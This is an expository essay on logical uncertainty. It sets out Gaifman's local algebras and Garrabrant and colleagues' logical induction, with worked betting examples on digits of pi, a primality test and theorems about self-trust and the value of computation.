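The problem does not arise when a program answers the question the bet depends on. If the reasoner computes s, they will bet on the winning side whatever the answer is, so they do at least as well as before in every world, possible or impossible, however the worlds are weighted. Savage's bettor is in this position if the program prints the digit. The weights matter only when the program gives a clue, such as L or the first half of a long calculation.

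The value of clues depends heavily on how the reasoner's credences fit the facts across many questions. Suppose the reasoner faces 100 pairs of statements like L and s, with the same credences each time, and that the proportions of true and false statements match the weights in the table. Betting at once wins 60 times and loses 40 times, for a gain of $20. Running the program each time gains $20 from the 50 pairs where L is true and $40 from the 50 where it is false, for a total of $60. Whether each statement is true is a matter of arithmetic, so the reasoner gains the extra $40 in every logically possible world, even though no single pair could have turned out differently.

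Suppose s is true in 35 of the 50 pairs where L is true, rather than the 15 that the reasoner's credences suggest. Betting immediately then wins 80 times and gains $60. Running the program first loses $20 on the pairs where L is true and gains $40 on the rest, for a total gain of $20. The computations were free, but the reasoner is $40 worse off than if they had bet immediately. Both reasoners have the same assurance from Good's theorem beforehand, because their credences are the same.

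## Gaifman's local algebras

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), the logician and philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that the alternatives a reasoner has to consider depend only on proofs that stay within a limited set of sentences. Forty years earlier, he had developed a theory of probability in which a reasoner must be certain of every theorem.

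### The earlier theory

*Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964) assigns probabilities to the sentences of first-order logic. Logical truths have probability 1, and logically equivalent sentences have the same probability. Gaifman and Snir (1982) explain that we can match each sentence with the set of worlds where it is true, so these probabilities are ordinary probabilities over sets of worlds. A person who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem.

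A further condition, now named after Gaifman, sets the probability of "every x has property F" equal to the limit of the probabilities of "a₁ has F", "a₁ and a₂ have F", and so on through all the named individuals. This helps a person learn from experience. Suppose someone gives credence 0.1 to "every x has F". As n grows, their credence that the first n individuals all have F falls towards 0.1. Their credence in the general claim, given that the first n have F, is 0.1 divided by that credence, so it rises towards 1.

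In arithmetic, the condition requires even more than certainty of the theorems. Each case of Fermat's Last Theorem is a calculation that a computer can check. If the theorem is true, each case has credence 1. Any finite conjunction of cases then also has credence 1, and so the limit of these credences is 1. The bettor of 1967 would have had to be certain of the theorem even if no proof of it existed.

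*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) extends the theory to higher-order logic, which can also quantify over properties and functions. One of its principles is that a person should not give credence 0 to a sentence that could be true, meaning one that is true in some model of the logic. A sentence that has a refutation is true in no model, so it doesn't count as one that could be true, even if nobody has found the refutation. The 2004 proposal excludes only sentences the reasoner could refute using their own limited stock of sentences.

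### Building a local algebra

A finite set of sentences P represents what the reasoner is working with. A local proof of B from A is a list of sentences from P that ends with B. Each sentence in the list is A, an axiom, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier sentences in the list.

The rest of the construction has three steps:

1. Write A ≤ B if there is a local proof of B from A. This relation orders the sentences in P by strength.
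2. Call A and B locally equivalent if A ≤ B and B ≤ A, and put locally equivalent sentences in the same class.
3. Combine classes with "and", "or" and "not" by combining their sentences. P must contain enough linking sentences for these operations to obey their usual laws.

These classes form the local algebra. Credences attach to the classes, so locally equivalent sentences have the same credence. Any sentence with a local proof from the axioms has credence 1. If A ≤ B, the credence in A is at most the credence in B. If P contains a proof that A and B are not both true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

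For Savage's bettor, P might contain the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", combinations of them, and the fact that exactly one is true. If P leaves out the calculation of the digit, no local proof rules out any of the ten. They are then the algebra's atoms, its smallest elements, and the bettor can give each a credence of 1/10. Nine of the atoms are in effect impossible worlds, which the bettor gets without listing the permitted impossibilities.

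Within P, the reasoner has to be perfect, and a machine can meet this requirement. Suppose P has 1,000 sentences and every rule uses at most two earlier lines. A program can go through all pairs of proved sentences, add any member of P that follows from a pair, and repeat until a pass adds nothing. It needs at most about 1,000 passes over a million pairs. No program could separate all the theorems of arithmetic from the non-theorems.

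### Why the limit is on sentences

Allowing any sentence in a proof but limiting the proof's length would not give an algebra. Suppose only proofs of up to 1,000 lines count. There may be a 600-line proof of B from A and a 600-line proof of C from B, but no proof of C from A within the limit. Provability within the limit is therefore not transitive. Two sentences could each be equivalent to a third without being equivalent to each other, so the sentences would not sort into the classes that an algebra needs.

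The credences would not respect the limit either. Credences that respect the links from A to B and from B to C must also respect the link from A to C, as Elga and Rayo found for obvious implications. But the limit was meant to leave the link from A to C open.

Local proofs avoid the problem because joining two proofs that use only sentences in P produces another that does too. A proof never needs to repeat a line, so if P has 1,000 sentences, no local proof needs more than 1,000 lines. A long calculation can still fail to be a local proof, but only because some of its lines are missing from P.

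A sentence outside P has no credence, because it belongs to no class and nothing settles how it relates to the sentences in P. This is different from having a credence of 1/2, which commits a person to paying up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Gaifman considered missing credences realistic, because he thought subjective probabilities shift with the context in which a person is reasoning, which the choice of P represents.

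### Ten tests of a large number

Gaifman's main example is a fast randomised test for prime numbers. In Michael Rabin's version, the computer picks a random number, called a base, and does a short calculation with the base and the number n under test. A prime passes with every base, while a composite number passes with at most a quarter of them.

Suppose a person gives "n is prime" a credence of 1/1000, which is about the proportion of primes among numbers of 434 digits. The number n then passes ten tests.

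- The odds that n is prime start at 1 to 999.
- A prime is certain to pass all ten tests, while a composite passes them with a probability of at most (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.
- The odds therefore rise to at least 1,048,576 to 999, or about 1,050 to 1.

The new credence is at least 0.99904, just above 1 − 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.99902). The starting credence matters a lot. If a composite could pass each test half the time, ten passes would raise the credence only to about 0.51.

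The standard theory cannot reproduce this reasoning, because it gives "n is prime" a credence of 0 or 1 from the start. Yet people use the test and become more confident each time n passes. In a local algebra that leaves out any proof or disproof of "n is prime", the starting credence can be 1/1000 and the calculation is ordinary conditionalising.

The example mixes chance with arithmetic. The choice of base is random, but whether n passes with a given base is as fixed as a digit of pi. Choosing at random protects the person from a bad selection of bases. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, but it passes the test with base 2. A bookmaker who knew that a person always used base 2 could offer them bets on whether 2,047 is prime. If a computer picks the bases with a pseudorandom generator, that choice is also deterministic, so even the protection depends on treating an unknown computation as chance.

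### The inscribed stones

Gaifman used an example about inscribed stones to argue that computing and experimenting deserve equal treatment. In a simple version, a mason has carved a digit on the underside of each stone in two rows. The mason chose the digits in the first row by rolling a ten-sided die and copied those in the second from a remote stretch of the digits of pi. A bettor can win $100 by naming the digit on a stone.

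Turning over a stone in the first row is an experiment, and the standard theory values it at $90. If the bettor knows where the second row's digits came from, the theory values turning over one of those stones at nothing, even though the bettor is just as ignorant of the digit. The bettor could also compute the digit. If turning the stone costs $5 in effort and computing costs $3, the bettor should compute. Comparing the two methods requires valuing both on a single scale, as ways to replace the same credence of 1/10 with certainty.

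A critic can reply that the die could have landed differently, while the digits of pi could not have been different. This difference is real and explains why a true clue about arithmetic can mislead in every possible world. But it doesn't affect how the bettor should choose between lifting the stone and doing the sum, since both reveal the same digit.

### Enlarging the set

In a local algebra, a computation adds sentences to the set P. When the bettor works out the digit, the lines of the calculation join P to form a larger set P′, and some sentences that had no local proof in P now have one in P′. Gaifman's rule is to conditionalise the old credences on T, the conjunction of the sentences in P that have become provable. The rule requires c(T) to be positive, so it doesn't apply to a reasoner who was certain that T was false.

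Suppose the reasoner has credence 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B and treats them as unrelated. The weights are 0.4 for both being true, 0.4 for A alone, 0.1 for B alone and 0.1 for neither. The enlargement then proves "if A then B". This removes the weight on A alone, so the credence in A falls to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the credence in B rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Dogramaci's rule required one credence to move but left open which one and how far. Gaifman's rule determines both, but only if P already contained "if A then B" or something locally equivalent. Otherwise the conjunction T would be empty, and the reasoner would keep the credences 0.8 and 0.5 even though B now follows from A.

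### When the rule satisfies reflection

Suppose the reasoner knows that the enlargement will prove either each sentence on a fixed list or its negation. With two sentences there are four possible conjunctions, exactly one of which is true. The conjunctions form a partition, so Gaifman's rule amounts to conditionalising on the true member of a partition, and reflection holds. In the example, if the enlargement is sure to settle "if A then B", it will prove either that sentence or "A and not-B", which has credence 0.4. The expected later credences are then 0.6 × 0.4/0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 in A and 0.6 × 0.5/0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.5 in B.

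Running the primality test with ten given bases also meets this condition, because the test for each base always ends in "pass" or "fail". If the chance that a composite passes one test is exactly 1/4, the credence of 0.001 that n is prime rises to about 0.004 after a pass and falls to 0 after a failure. A pass has a probability of about 0.25, so the expected credence after the test is still 0.001.

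Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2004) brings out a further assumption, that the reasoner knows when the enlargement is complete. Present credences are an average of later ones because the pieces of evidence a person might have at a given time form a partition. In systems where an agent may not know what time it is, even stating a suitable version of reflection is hard. A reasoner who has to bet during a calculation, without knowing how far it has got, cannot tell when the enlargement is complete.

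Reflection can fail if what the enlargement proves depends on the answer. This can happen because, for many mathematical questions, one answer is easier to prove than the other. To prove that an equation has a solution, it is enough to give one, but proving that it has none may take a long general argument.

Suppose P contains the sentences "the first equation has a solution" and "the second equation has a solution". Enlarging P to P′ adds the calculations for every candidate below 1,000. The reasoner is sure, on good advice, that any solution lies below 1,000, but P′ contains no proof of this, so it cannot be used to prove that either equation has no solution.

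| Equations with a solution | Present credence | Newly provable sentences in P | Later credence that both have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3 | Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.3 | The first | 0.5 |
| Only the second | 0.3 | The second | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | None | 0.3 |

The later credences follow from Gaifman's rule. If only the first sentence becomes provable, the reasoner conditionalises on it and has credence 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 that both equations have solutions. The expected later credence in this is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.63, more than twice the present 0.3. Reflection fails too, since the two equations never both have solutions when the later credence is 0.5.

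This can lose the reasoner money. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if both equations have solutions. The reasoner declines it now because its expected value is −10 cents. After the enlargement, the reasoner will buy it if anything has become provable. They gain 60 cents with probability 0.3 and lose 40 cents with probability 0.6, so the free enlargement has an expected value of 18 − 24 = −6 cents.

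The rule conditions on the content of the sentences that have become provable and ignores which sentences have not, as it does when the search finds nothing. It fails the test that Grünwald and Halpern describe, because the report "only the first sentence became provable" is certain if only the first equation has a solution and impossible if both equations do.

This can be repaired within Gaifman's framework. P′ is finite, so searching it always determines whether it contains a proof of a given sentence. The reasoner can add sentences such as "P′ proves that the first equation has a solution" to P, give them credences, and conditionalise on all the answers, including the negative ones. These answers do form a fixed list. In the example, the reasoner then buys the ticket only when both sentences become provable, and the enlargement is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 cents.

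The repair uses resources that the theory was meant to save. In Grünwald and Halpern's example, a computer tracks which of 100 people have a disease. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and the computer may be unable to check whether a combination fits every report it has received. The repair adds even more possibilities, because it also records what else each source might have reported.

### How far a troll can steer the reasoner

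Gaifman's rule also partly protects against someone who selects true theorems to mislead. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, the troll lowers a reasoner's credence in x by showing that x implies t, a theorem the reasoner doubts, without revealing that t is itself provable. The easiest way to prove "x implies t" is to prove t first. In a local algebra, that proof puts t among the provable sentences of P′. If t was already in P, the rule then conditions on t as well, and the trick fails against a reasoner who regarded x and t as unrelated. To avoid this, the troll has to find a proof that starts from x and never establishes t on its own.

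A fixed P also limits how long the steering can last. Each theorem that changes a credence removes the weight from at least one atom, so a reasoner who starts with 1,000 atoms can change their credences at most 999 times. The limit disappears if P keeps growing, because new sentences add new atoms. Demski asked which principles a reasoner should follow when choosing what to prove next, to avoid misleading themselves. For a reasoner with a local algebra, the question becomes which sentences to add to P, and Gaifman's rule applies only after the reasoner has chosen them.

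### Sentences with no earlier credence

The tests above concern sentences already in P. A sentence N that first appears in P′ has no earlier credence for its expected later credence to equal, so the martingale property and reflection are undefined for N. A person offered a bet on N also can't calculate the value of information, because betting before the enlargement has no expected utility to compare with that of betting afterward. Eisenstat's prior in *An Untrollable Mathematician* avoids this problem because it gives every sentence a positive probability from the beginning.

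The bettor can avoid the difficulty by including in P the sentence the bet depends on but not the calculation that settles it. This works for a digit of pi, where the bettor knows the question in advance, but not for the definitions and lemmas that people invent during a proof.

When N arrives, the reasoner has to give it a credence without needlessly changing the old ones. Hutter and colleagues work out when credences in a limited set of sentences can be extended to all sentences, though their extensions assume logical omniscience. They choose among the possible extensions by minimizing relative entropy, a measure from information theory of how far credences depart from some starting point.

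When used to update credences, this method can shift them in a foreseeable direction. Grünwald and Halpern discuss Bas van Fraassen's example of Judy Benjamin, a soldier lost in a region with two Blue areas and two Red ones, who gives each area a credence of 1/4. A radio message tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one Red area rather than the other. Minimum relative entropy raises her credence in Blue from 0.5 to about 0.53. Any odds other than even would also have raised it.

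The same thing could happen to a reasoner who adds N. Suppose their credence in an old sentence R is 0.5, and they start with N as likely as not, then decide that N is three times as likely as not-N given R. Minimum relative entropy would lower their credence in R to about 0.47, although they have learned nothing about R. A safer method keeps the weight of 0.5 on R and divides it into 0.375 for N and 0.125 for not-N. The old credences then stay the same until the enlargement proves something about the old sentences.

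### Gaifman against Hacking

Gaifman criticised Hacking's theory for having too little structure. Hacking put no closure condition on knowledge, so his theory does not specify which inferences a person may fail to draw. Without a fixed relation of implication, there are no classes of equivalent sentences to assign credences to, and each new piece of knowledge can change the constraints unpredictably.

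In a local algebra, a reasoner whose set P contains p, "if p then q" and q must have credences that respect the inference. If P contains every line of a long calculation, the credences must respect the whole chain, even if the reasoner has only checked the links separately. The reasoner is exempt only if a line is missing from P. This gives a definite answer to Eells's complaint that Hacking counts people as rational even when they overlook a glaring incoherence. Under Gaifman's theory, they have broken a rule if the sentences that expose the incoherence are in P.

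Hacking's theory fits people better in other respects. Soysal's mathematician Ola has all the axioms and rules on one sheet of paper but has not drawn every possible inference from them. Hacking can say that she does not yet know the result, whereas Gaifman has to say that some lines of the proof are not in her P. This is plausible for a long proof whose intermediate lines nobody has written down, but less so for a student who has copied out every line and is still checking that each follows from the ones before.

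### What a bet on such a sentence pays

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who prefer to treat uncertainty about mathematics as a degree of incoherence, raised two objections to local algebras. The first concerns bets, which in de Finetti's theory are quantities with a definite value in each possible state. If A and B are logically equivalent but the proof lies outside P, a $1 ticket on A and a $1 ticket on B pay the same amount in every possible state, yet a reasoner may have credence 0.3 in A and 0.6 in B. That reasoner will sell the first ticket for 30 cents and buy the second for 60, and is certain to lose 30 cents. If the tickets are different bets because they pay differently at some atoms of the local algebra, it is unclear what it would mean to be paid at an atom that could not be actual.

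The best reply is to specify how the bet is settled. The two parties can agree that an enlargement will decide it, such as a full calculation of the digit, and that the bookmaker will pay according to the sentence it proves. The atoms then stand for the results of the calculation that P does not rule out. Before the calculation, a bookmaker restricted to P cannot tell that the tickets on A and B are worth the same, and so cannot identify the sure loss. Agreeing on a settlement makes the bet intelligible to both parties, but only for questions that the enlargement is certain to answer. A ticket on a sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute might never be settled.

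Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's second objection is that a person's doubts need not match what is provable within P. Someone may be certain that a huge number is prime because a reference book lists it, even though their P contains no proof of it. The same person may hesitate over a two-line inference with all its sentences in front of them.

In 2026 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made a related point about theories of logical omniscience. He considers a chess player who misses a checkmate. When somebody explains the moves, none of the facts is new to the player, who already knew where each piece could go but had not combined this knowledge in a form that could guide a move. Schwarz thinks that understanding such failures requires a model of how people store and retrieve information, and that many authors only describe what people do and don't recognise.

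One can defend local algebras as a standard for reasoners instead of a description of them. Testimony is then no problem, since a person can give a sentence high credence without a proof. The theory is also correct to treat the hesitation over two lines as a mistake. But the standard applies only after somebody has chosen P, and a critic can always excuse the hesitation by choosing a smaller P. A program that keeps its sentences in a list and searches the list exhaustively leaves no such choice, because P is the set of sentences in the list.

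Even for that program, the rules barely constrain the starting credences. It could give "the digit is 3" a credence of 0.9 at every position of pi it has not yet computed, and treat the positions as unrelated. After computing a thousand digits and finding about a hundred 3s, it would still have a credence of 0.9 that the next digit is 3. Its credences would be coherent on each set P, and every update would follow Gaifman's rule.

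## Logical induction

Gaifman's rules let a reasoner ignore how often a 3 has turned up among the digits of pi. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that excludes this reasoner. The standard weakens the Dutch book argument by forbidding only losses that a bookmaker with limited computing power could keep inflicting forever, rather than every sure loss.

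### A market in sentences

Every day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and must buy and sell at that price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a credence. A program called the deductive process adds theorems to a list. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

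Traders try to profit from the reasoner's mistakes. A trader is a rule that determines how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell each day, given all the prices up to and including that day's. The rule has to meet two conditions:

- **Efficiency.** A program can write out the rule for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- **Continuity.** A small change in the prices makes only a small change in the order.

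The theorems listed so far leave many sentences unsettled, so a trader's shares often have no definite value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them under every assignment of true and false that agrees with those theorems and respects "and", "or" and "not". Many of these assignments are impossible worlds. A trader exploits the market if the values, taken over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that the trader can win without limit while risking a bounded sum. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

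Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 11, the trader has risked $5 by then. From that day on, every share is worth 50 cents more than it cost, so the winnings grow without bound.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each spends $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment.

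A bettor can lose any finite amount and still satisfy the criterion. Savage's bettor, who loses 90 cents to a bookmaker who knows the digit, may therefore satisfy it. The bettor violates it only by continuing to lose on bets where an efficient trader could find the winning side.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can calculate such prices. Their algorithm has three parts:

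1. It lists all efficient traders, by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and on day n it considers the first n.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down the copy's orders so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget. It then merges the copies into one large trader, in which trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b).
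3. It sets prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true.

The third part works because the large trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. Any set of prices can be adjusted by adding the trader's order for each sentence to its price, then replacing results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. Because this adjustment is continuous, it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices.

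The large trader therefore gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 in total. If some trader exploited the market, a copy of it with a large enough budget would too. That copy has a fixed weight in the large trader, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. So the large trader would also gain without limit, which contradicts the $1 bound.

### Digits of pi at Ackermann positions

The Ackermann function grows so fast that Ack(n, n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, but for n = 4 it has too many digits to write down. Let sentence n be the claim that the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Sentence n is quick to write down, but as n grows, checking it soon takes longer than anyone could wait.

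Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing these sentences at 15 cents. A trader can sell a share in each, pay out $1 on about one in ten, and gain 5 cents a share on average. Because results arrive slowly, the trader must keep few shares open at once, but the criterion has no deadline for making a profit. If the price stayed at 5 cents, another trader would gain by buying. So the price of sentence n on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows, long before any program has computed the digit. Xu and colleagues obtained a probability of 1/10 by drawing the position at random, whereas here the reasoner knows the position and gets its credence from the record of similar sentences.

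Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any efficiently generated sequence of sentences that arithmetic can settle, provided the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p. A sequence is pseudorandom in this sense if the proportion of true sentences tends to p, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite part of it that an efficient program could pick out using the market's prices. The example assumes that the remote digits of pi behave this way, as they appear to.

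The positions have to be this remote because a logical inductor learns to price the nth digit of pi almost correctly by day n. A program can compute that digit in a time that grows as a modest power of n, so it can efficiently list the true statements "the first digit is 3", "the second digit is 1" and so on. By a theorem called provability induction, the price of sentence n on day n tends to $1 for any efficiently generated sequence of theorems.

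Provability induction applies however long the proofs are. If a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, the reasoner learns to be nearly certain by day n that the program's output on input n is one of these, even if the run takes far longer. But neither theorem determines the probability that the reasoner assigns on a particular day to a single sentence, such as one about the millionth digit.

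### Coherence in the limit

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high, which the logical induction criterion rules out. A troll who controls the order of the theorems therefore cannot keep a credence oscillating forever. The limiting prices obey the probability axioms, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0.

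No program can produce fully coherent prices on a finite day, because it could then separate the theorems of arithmetic from the refutable sentences. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that if credences satisfy Gaifman's condition and give 1 to every truth of arithmetic, no formula of arithmetic can define them, so no program can compute them either. Credences that have to respect only what the axioms prove can be defined by such a formula, but no program can compute them.

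Early prices can be severely incoherent. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs 1 cent, so the usual formula, which divides the first price by the second, gives a credence of 1,200% in "A and B" given B. They cap such ratios at 100% and prove that the resulting conditional prices form another logical inductor, for the theory with B added as an axiom.

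### Four theorems about later prices

The value of information depends on what a reasoner now expects their later credences to be. A program computes a logical inductor's prices, and arithmetic can describe programs, so the inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own later prices.

Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that arithmetic defines, such as the output of a long calculation. If Pₙ is the price on day n, the expectation of X on that day is

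Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × (Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")).

On day 4, for instance, prices of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 would give an expectation of 0.5.

For each n, let m = f(n) be a later day that a program can identify in a time that grows as some power of m. It may be tomorrow or a day unimaginably far off. Let Xₙ and Aₙ be the nth members of efficiently generated sequences, one of quantities between 0 and 1 and the other of sentences. The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides tends to 0 as n grows, and ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to 0. The section of *Logical Induction* on self-trust contains these four theorems:

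- **Expected future expectations.** Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)").
- **No expected net update.** Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(Aₙ)").
- **No expected net update under conditionals.** Eₙ("Xₙ × wₘ") ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ"). Here wₘ is a weight from 0 to 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m, by a formula that an efficient program can write out.
- **Self-trust.** Eₙ("1(Aₙ) × I") ≳ pₙ × Eₙ("I"). Here 1(Aₙ) is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if not, and pₙ is a threshold that may depend continuously on the prices up to day n. I is 0 if Pₘ(Aₙ) is at most pₙ, 1 if it exceeds pₙ by more than a margin δₙ, and rises steadily in between. The margins are positive fractions that an efficient program can list.

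The first two theorems are approximate versions of the martingale property, one for quantities and one for sentences.

The conditional theorem is an approximate version of reflection. Let Xₙ be 1(Aₙ), and let wₘ be 1 when the later price of Aₙ is x and fall steadily to 0 as the price moves 0.01 away from x. The right-hand side is then within 0.01 × Eₙ("wₘ") of x × Eₙ("wₘ"). Dividing both sides by Eₙ("wₘ") shows that the present credence in Aₙ, given that its later price will be about x, is about x. This works only if Eₙ("wₘ") stays above some positive number. If the reasoner becomes increasingly certain that the later price will not be near x, the error may be larger than the quantities it affects.

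Self-trust is one-sided. Conditional on the later price of a sentence being above p, the present credence in it is at least about p. This resembles Simple Trust, which Dorst and colleagues found too weak to protect a person in every decision.

Reflection cannot hold exactly for every sentence, because some sentences are about prices. Let Aₙ state that its own price on day m will be below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, Aₙ is false, so the present credence in Aₙ given such a price should be near 0, whereas reflection would require at least 0.5. Continuous weights avoid the conflict because they barely distinguish a price just above 50 cents from one just below. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a sentence, on the day it refers to, approaches 50 cents. It ends up so close that no efficient trader can exploit the difference.

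### An approximate version of Good's theorem

The conditional theorem leads to a version of Good's theorem for logical inductors. *Logical Induction* does not state this version, but the derivation below uses its results.

Suppose the reasoner can choose among k acts on day n or wait until day m to choose. The acts have utilities U₁, …, Uₖ between 0 and 1, which efficient programs can specify for each n. Waiting does not change these utilities, and no two decisions share the same later day. Let xᵢ be the reasoner's expectation of Uᵢ on day m, Eₘ(Uᵢ), and let M be the largest xᵢ.

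The later reasoner needs a continuous rule for choosing. One such rule divides the stake among the acts whose expectations are within a small margin δ of the highest expectation, M. If xᵢ is the expectation of act i, let sᵢ be the larger of 0 and xᵢ − M + δ, and let the act's share be wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + sₖ). The best act has s = δ, so the rule never divides by zero. If the expectations are 0.600, 0.595 and 0.400 and δ is 0.01, the shares are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

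1. Waiting has utility W = w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ. Expectations add up approximately, so Eₙ(W) ≈ Eₙ("w₁U₁") + … + Eₙ("wₖUₖ").
2. By the conditional theorem, Eₙ("wᵢUᵢ") ≈ Eₙ("wᵢxᵢ") for each act i.
3. Adding these up gives Eₙ(W) ≈ Eₙ("w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ").
4. The rule uses only acts within δ of the best, so w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ ≥ M − δ ≥ xⱼ − δ for every act j. Arithmetic proves this, and the market's expectations learn to respect what arithmetic proves. So Eₙ(W) ≳ Eₙ("xⱼ") − δ.
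5. By the theorem on expected future expectations, Eₙ("xⱼ") ≈ Eₙ(Uⱼ).
6. Therefore Eₙ(W) ≳ Eₙ(Uⱼ) − δ for every act j, including whichever act is best on day n.

Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting now, apart from δ and an error that tends to 0. The margin δ may also shrink to 0 as n grows. The number of acts has to stay fixed because each act adds its own error to the sum.

Suppose, for example, that the acts are the ten guesses at the digit at position Ack(n, n), and that winning $100 has utility 1. Each guess is worth about $10 on day n. If day m is late enough that the digit is on the list and the prices have settled, the later reasoner will name the right digit. Waiting is then worth about $90 more than guessing, as it was for Savage's bettor.

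A rule with a sharp cut-off can break the guarantee. Suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1 if its own price on day m is below 50 cents. A later reasoner who buys it whenever the price is 50 cents or more always loses 50 cents, because the ticket then pays nothing. The reasoner on day n thinks there is about an even chance that the price will be 50 cents or more, so the expected loss is about 25 cents from waiting and zero from refusing the ticket now. Under the continuous rule, the later reasoner puts about half the stake on the ticket whether the price is just above or just below 50 cents, so the expected gains and losses cancel.

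### Whether the gains are real

Good's theorem does not protect a reasoner whose credences fit the facts badly, such as the one who gave s a credence of 0.3 given L when s was true in 70% of such cases. A logical inductor cannot make that mistake indefinitely if it keeps learning the answers, because a trader could buy shares in s at 30 cents whenever L turned out true and gain 40 cents a share on average.

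Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for efficiently generated sequences of sentences that arithmetic can settle. It applies to any infinite subsequence that a trader could pick out from the prices, provided that an efficient program can always find the truth values of the earlier sentences in the subsequence before the reasoner has to price the next one. The average difference between the price and the truth value over that subsequence then tends to 0.

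Without such feedback the guarantee is weaker. For example, the sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with every sentence in a block true if a remote digit of pi chosen for that block is even, and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is sensible throughout. But each completed block makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the proportion of true ones keeps swinging between about 90% or more and about 10% or less. In this case the theory guarantees only that the average error comes close to 0 again and again.

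### No protection on a particular day

A logical inductor remains a logical inductor after any change to its prices for finitely many sentences on the first million days. If a trader exploited the new prices, a second trader could wait out the first million days and then place the first one's orders, calculated as if the early prices had been the new ones. The two traders' winnings would differ only by what the first one gained or lost in those million days. The second trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible.

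So on day 1,000,000 the prices may match the credences of the person facing the faulty procedure, who expected to lose a $1 bet. A free day of computation then has an expected value of −$1 by the reasoner's own prices. The criterion therefore also implies no rate of convergence, since for any proposed rate, some logical inductor converges more slowly.

Choosing a particular inductor does not remove the difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take any theorem and any margin and calculate a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. One could use such a program to determine whether a sentence is a theorem, by searching for a proof while watching the price and answering "not a theorem" if the price was ever outside a margin after the day calculated for that margin. This result concerns theorem prices, but the paper gives no usable bound on the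 error in the derivation above either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the lack of effective estimates of a reasoner's computing needs as a gap in the theory.

### Sentences that never pay out

If arithmetic can neither prove nor refute a sentence, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the sentence's price converges to a number strictly between $0 and $1. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, a logical inductor learns to assign a price near $0 to the claim that a contradiction can be proved in at most g(n) symbols. But the price of the general statement that no contradiction exists still converges to less than $1.

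One earlier argument for reflection followed a reasoner's credences until they reached the truth value, which the prices of these sentences never do. The approximate version of Good's theorem covers tickets on these sentences, but it only compares prices on one day with prices on another, and there may never be a result that shows whether the purchase was a good one. The prices are still partly constrained, because a trader can profit from inconsistent prices on related sentences, such as A, B and "A or B".

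A related theorem applies to searches that never end. Suppose a program runs forever, but this cannot be proved in arithmetic. The reasoner never becomes certain that the program will not stop, but learns to give almost no credence to its stopping within g(n) steps. The reasoner therefore comes to expect little from waiting for such a search.

### Choosing what to compute

The self-trust theorems compare the algorithm's prices before and after whatever computing it does between two dates, rather than comparing two programs that a reasoner could run. Savage's bettor had to decide whether to compute one particular digit, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm cannot direct its effort towards a chosen question. They speculate that a second algorithm might direct this effort, using a partly trained inductor to learn which facts bear on the question.

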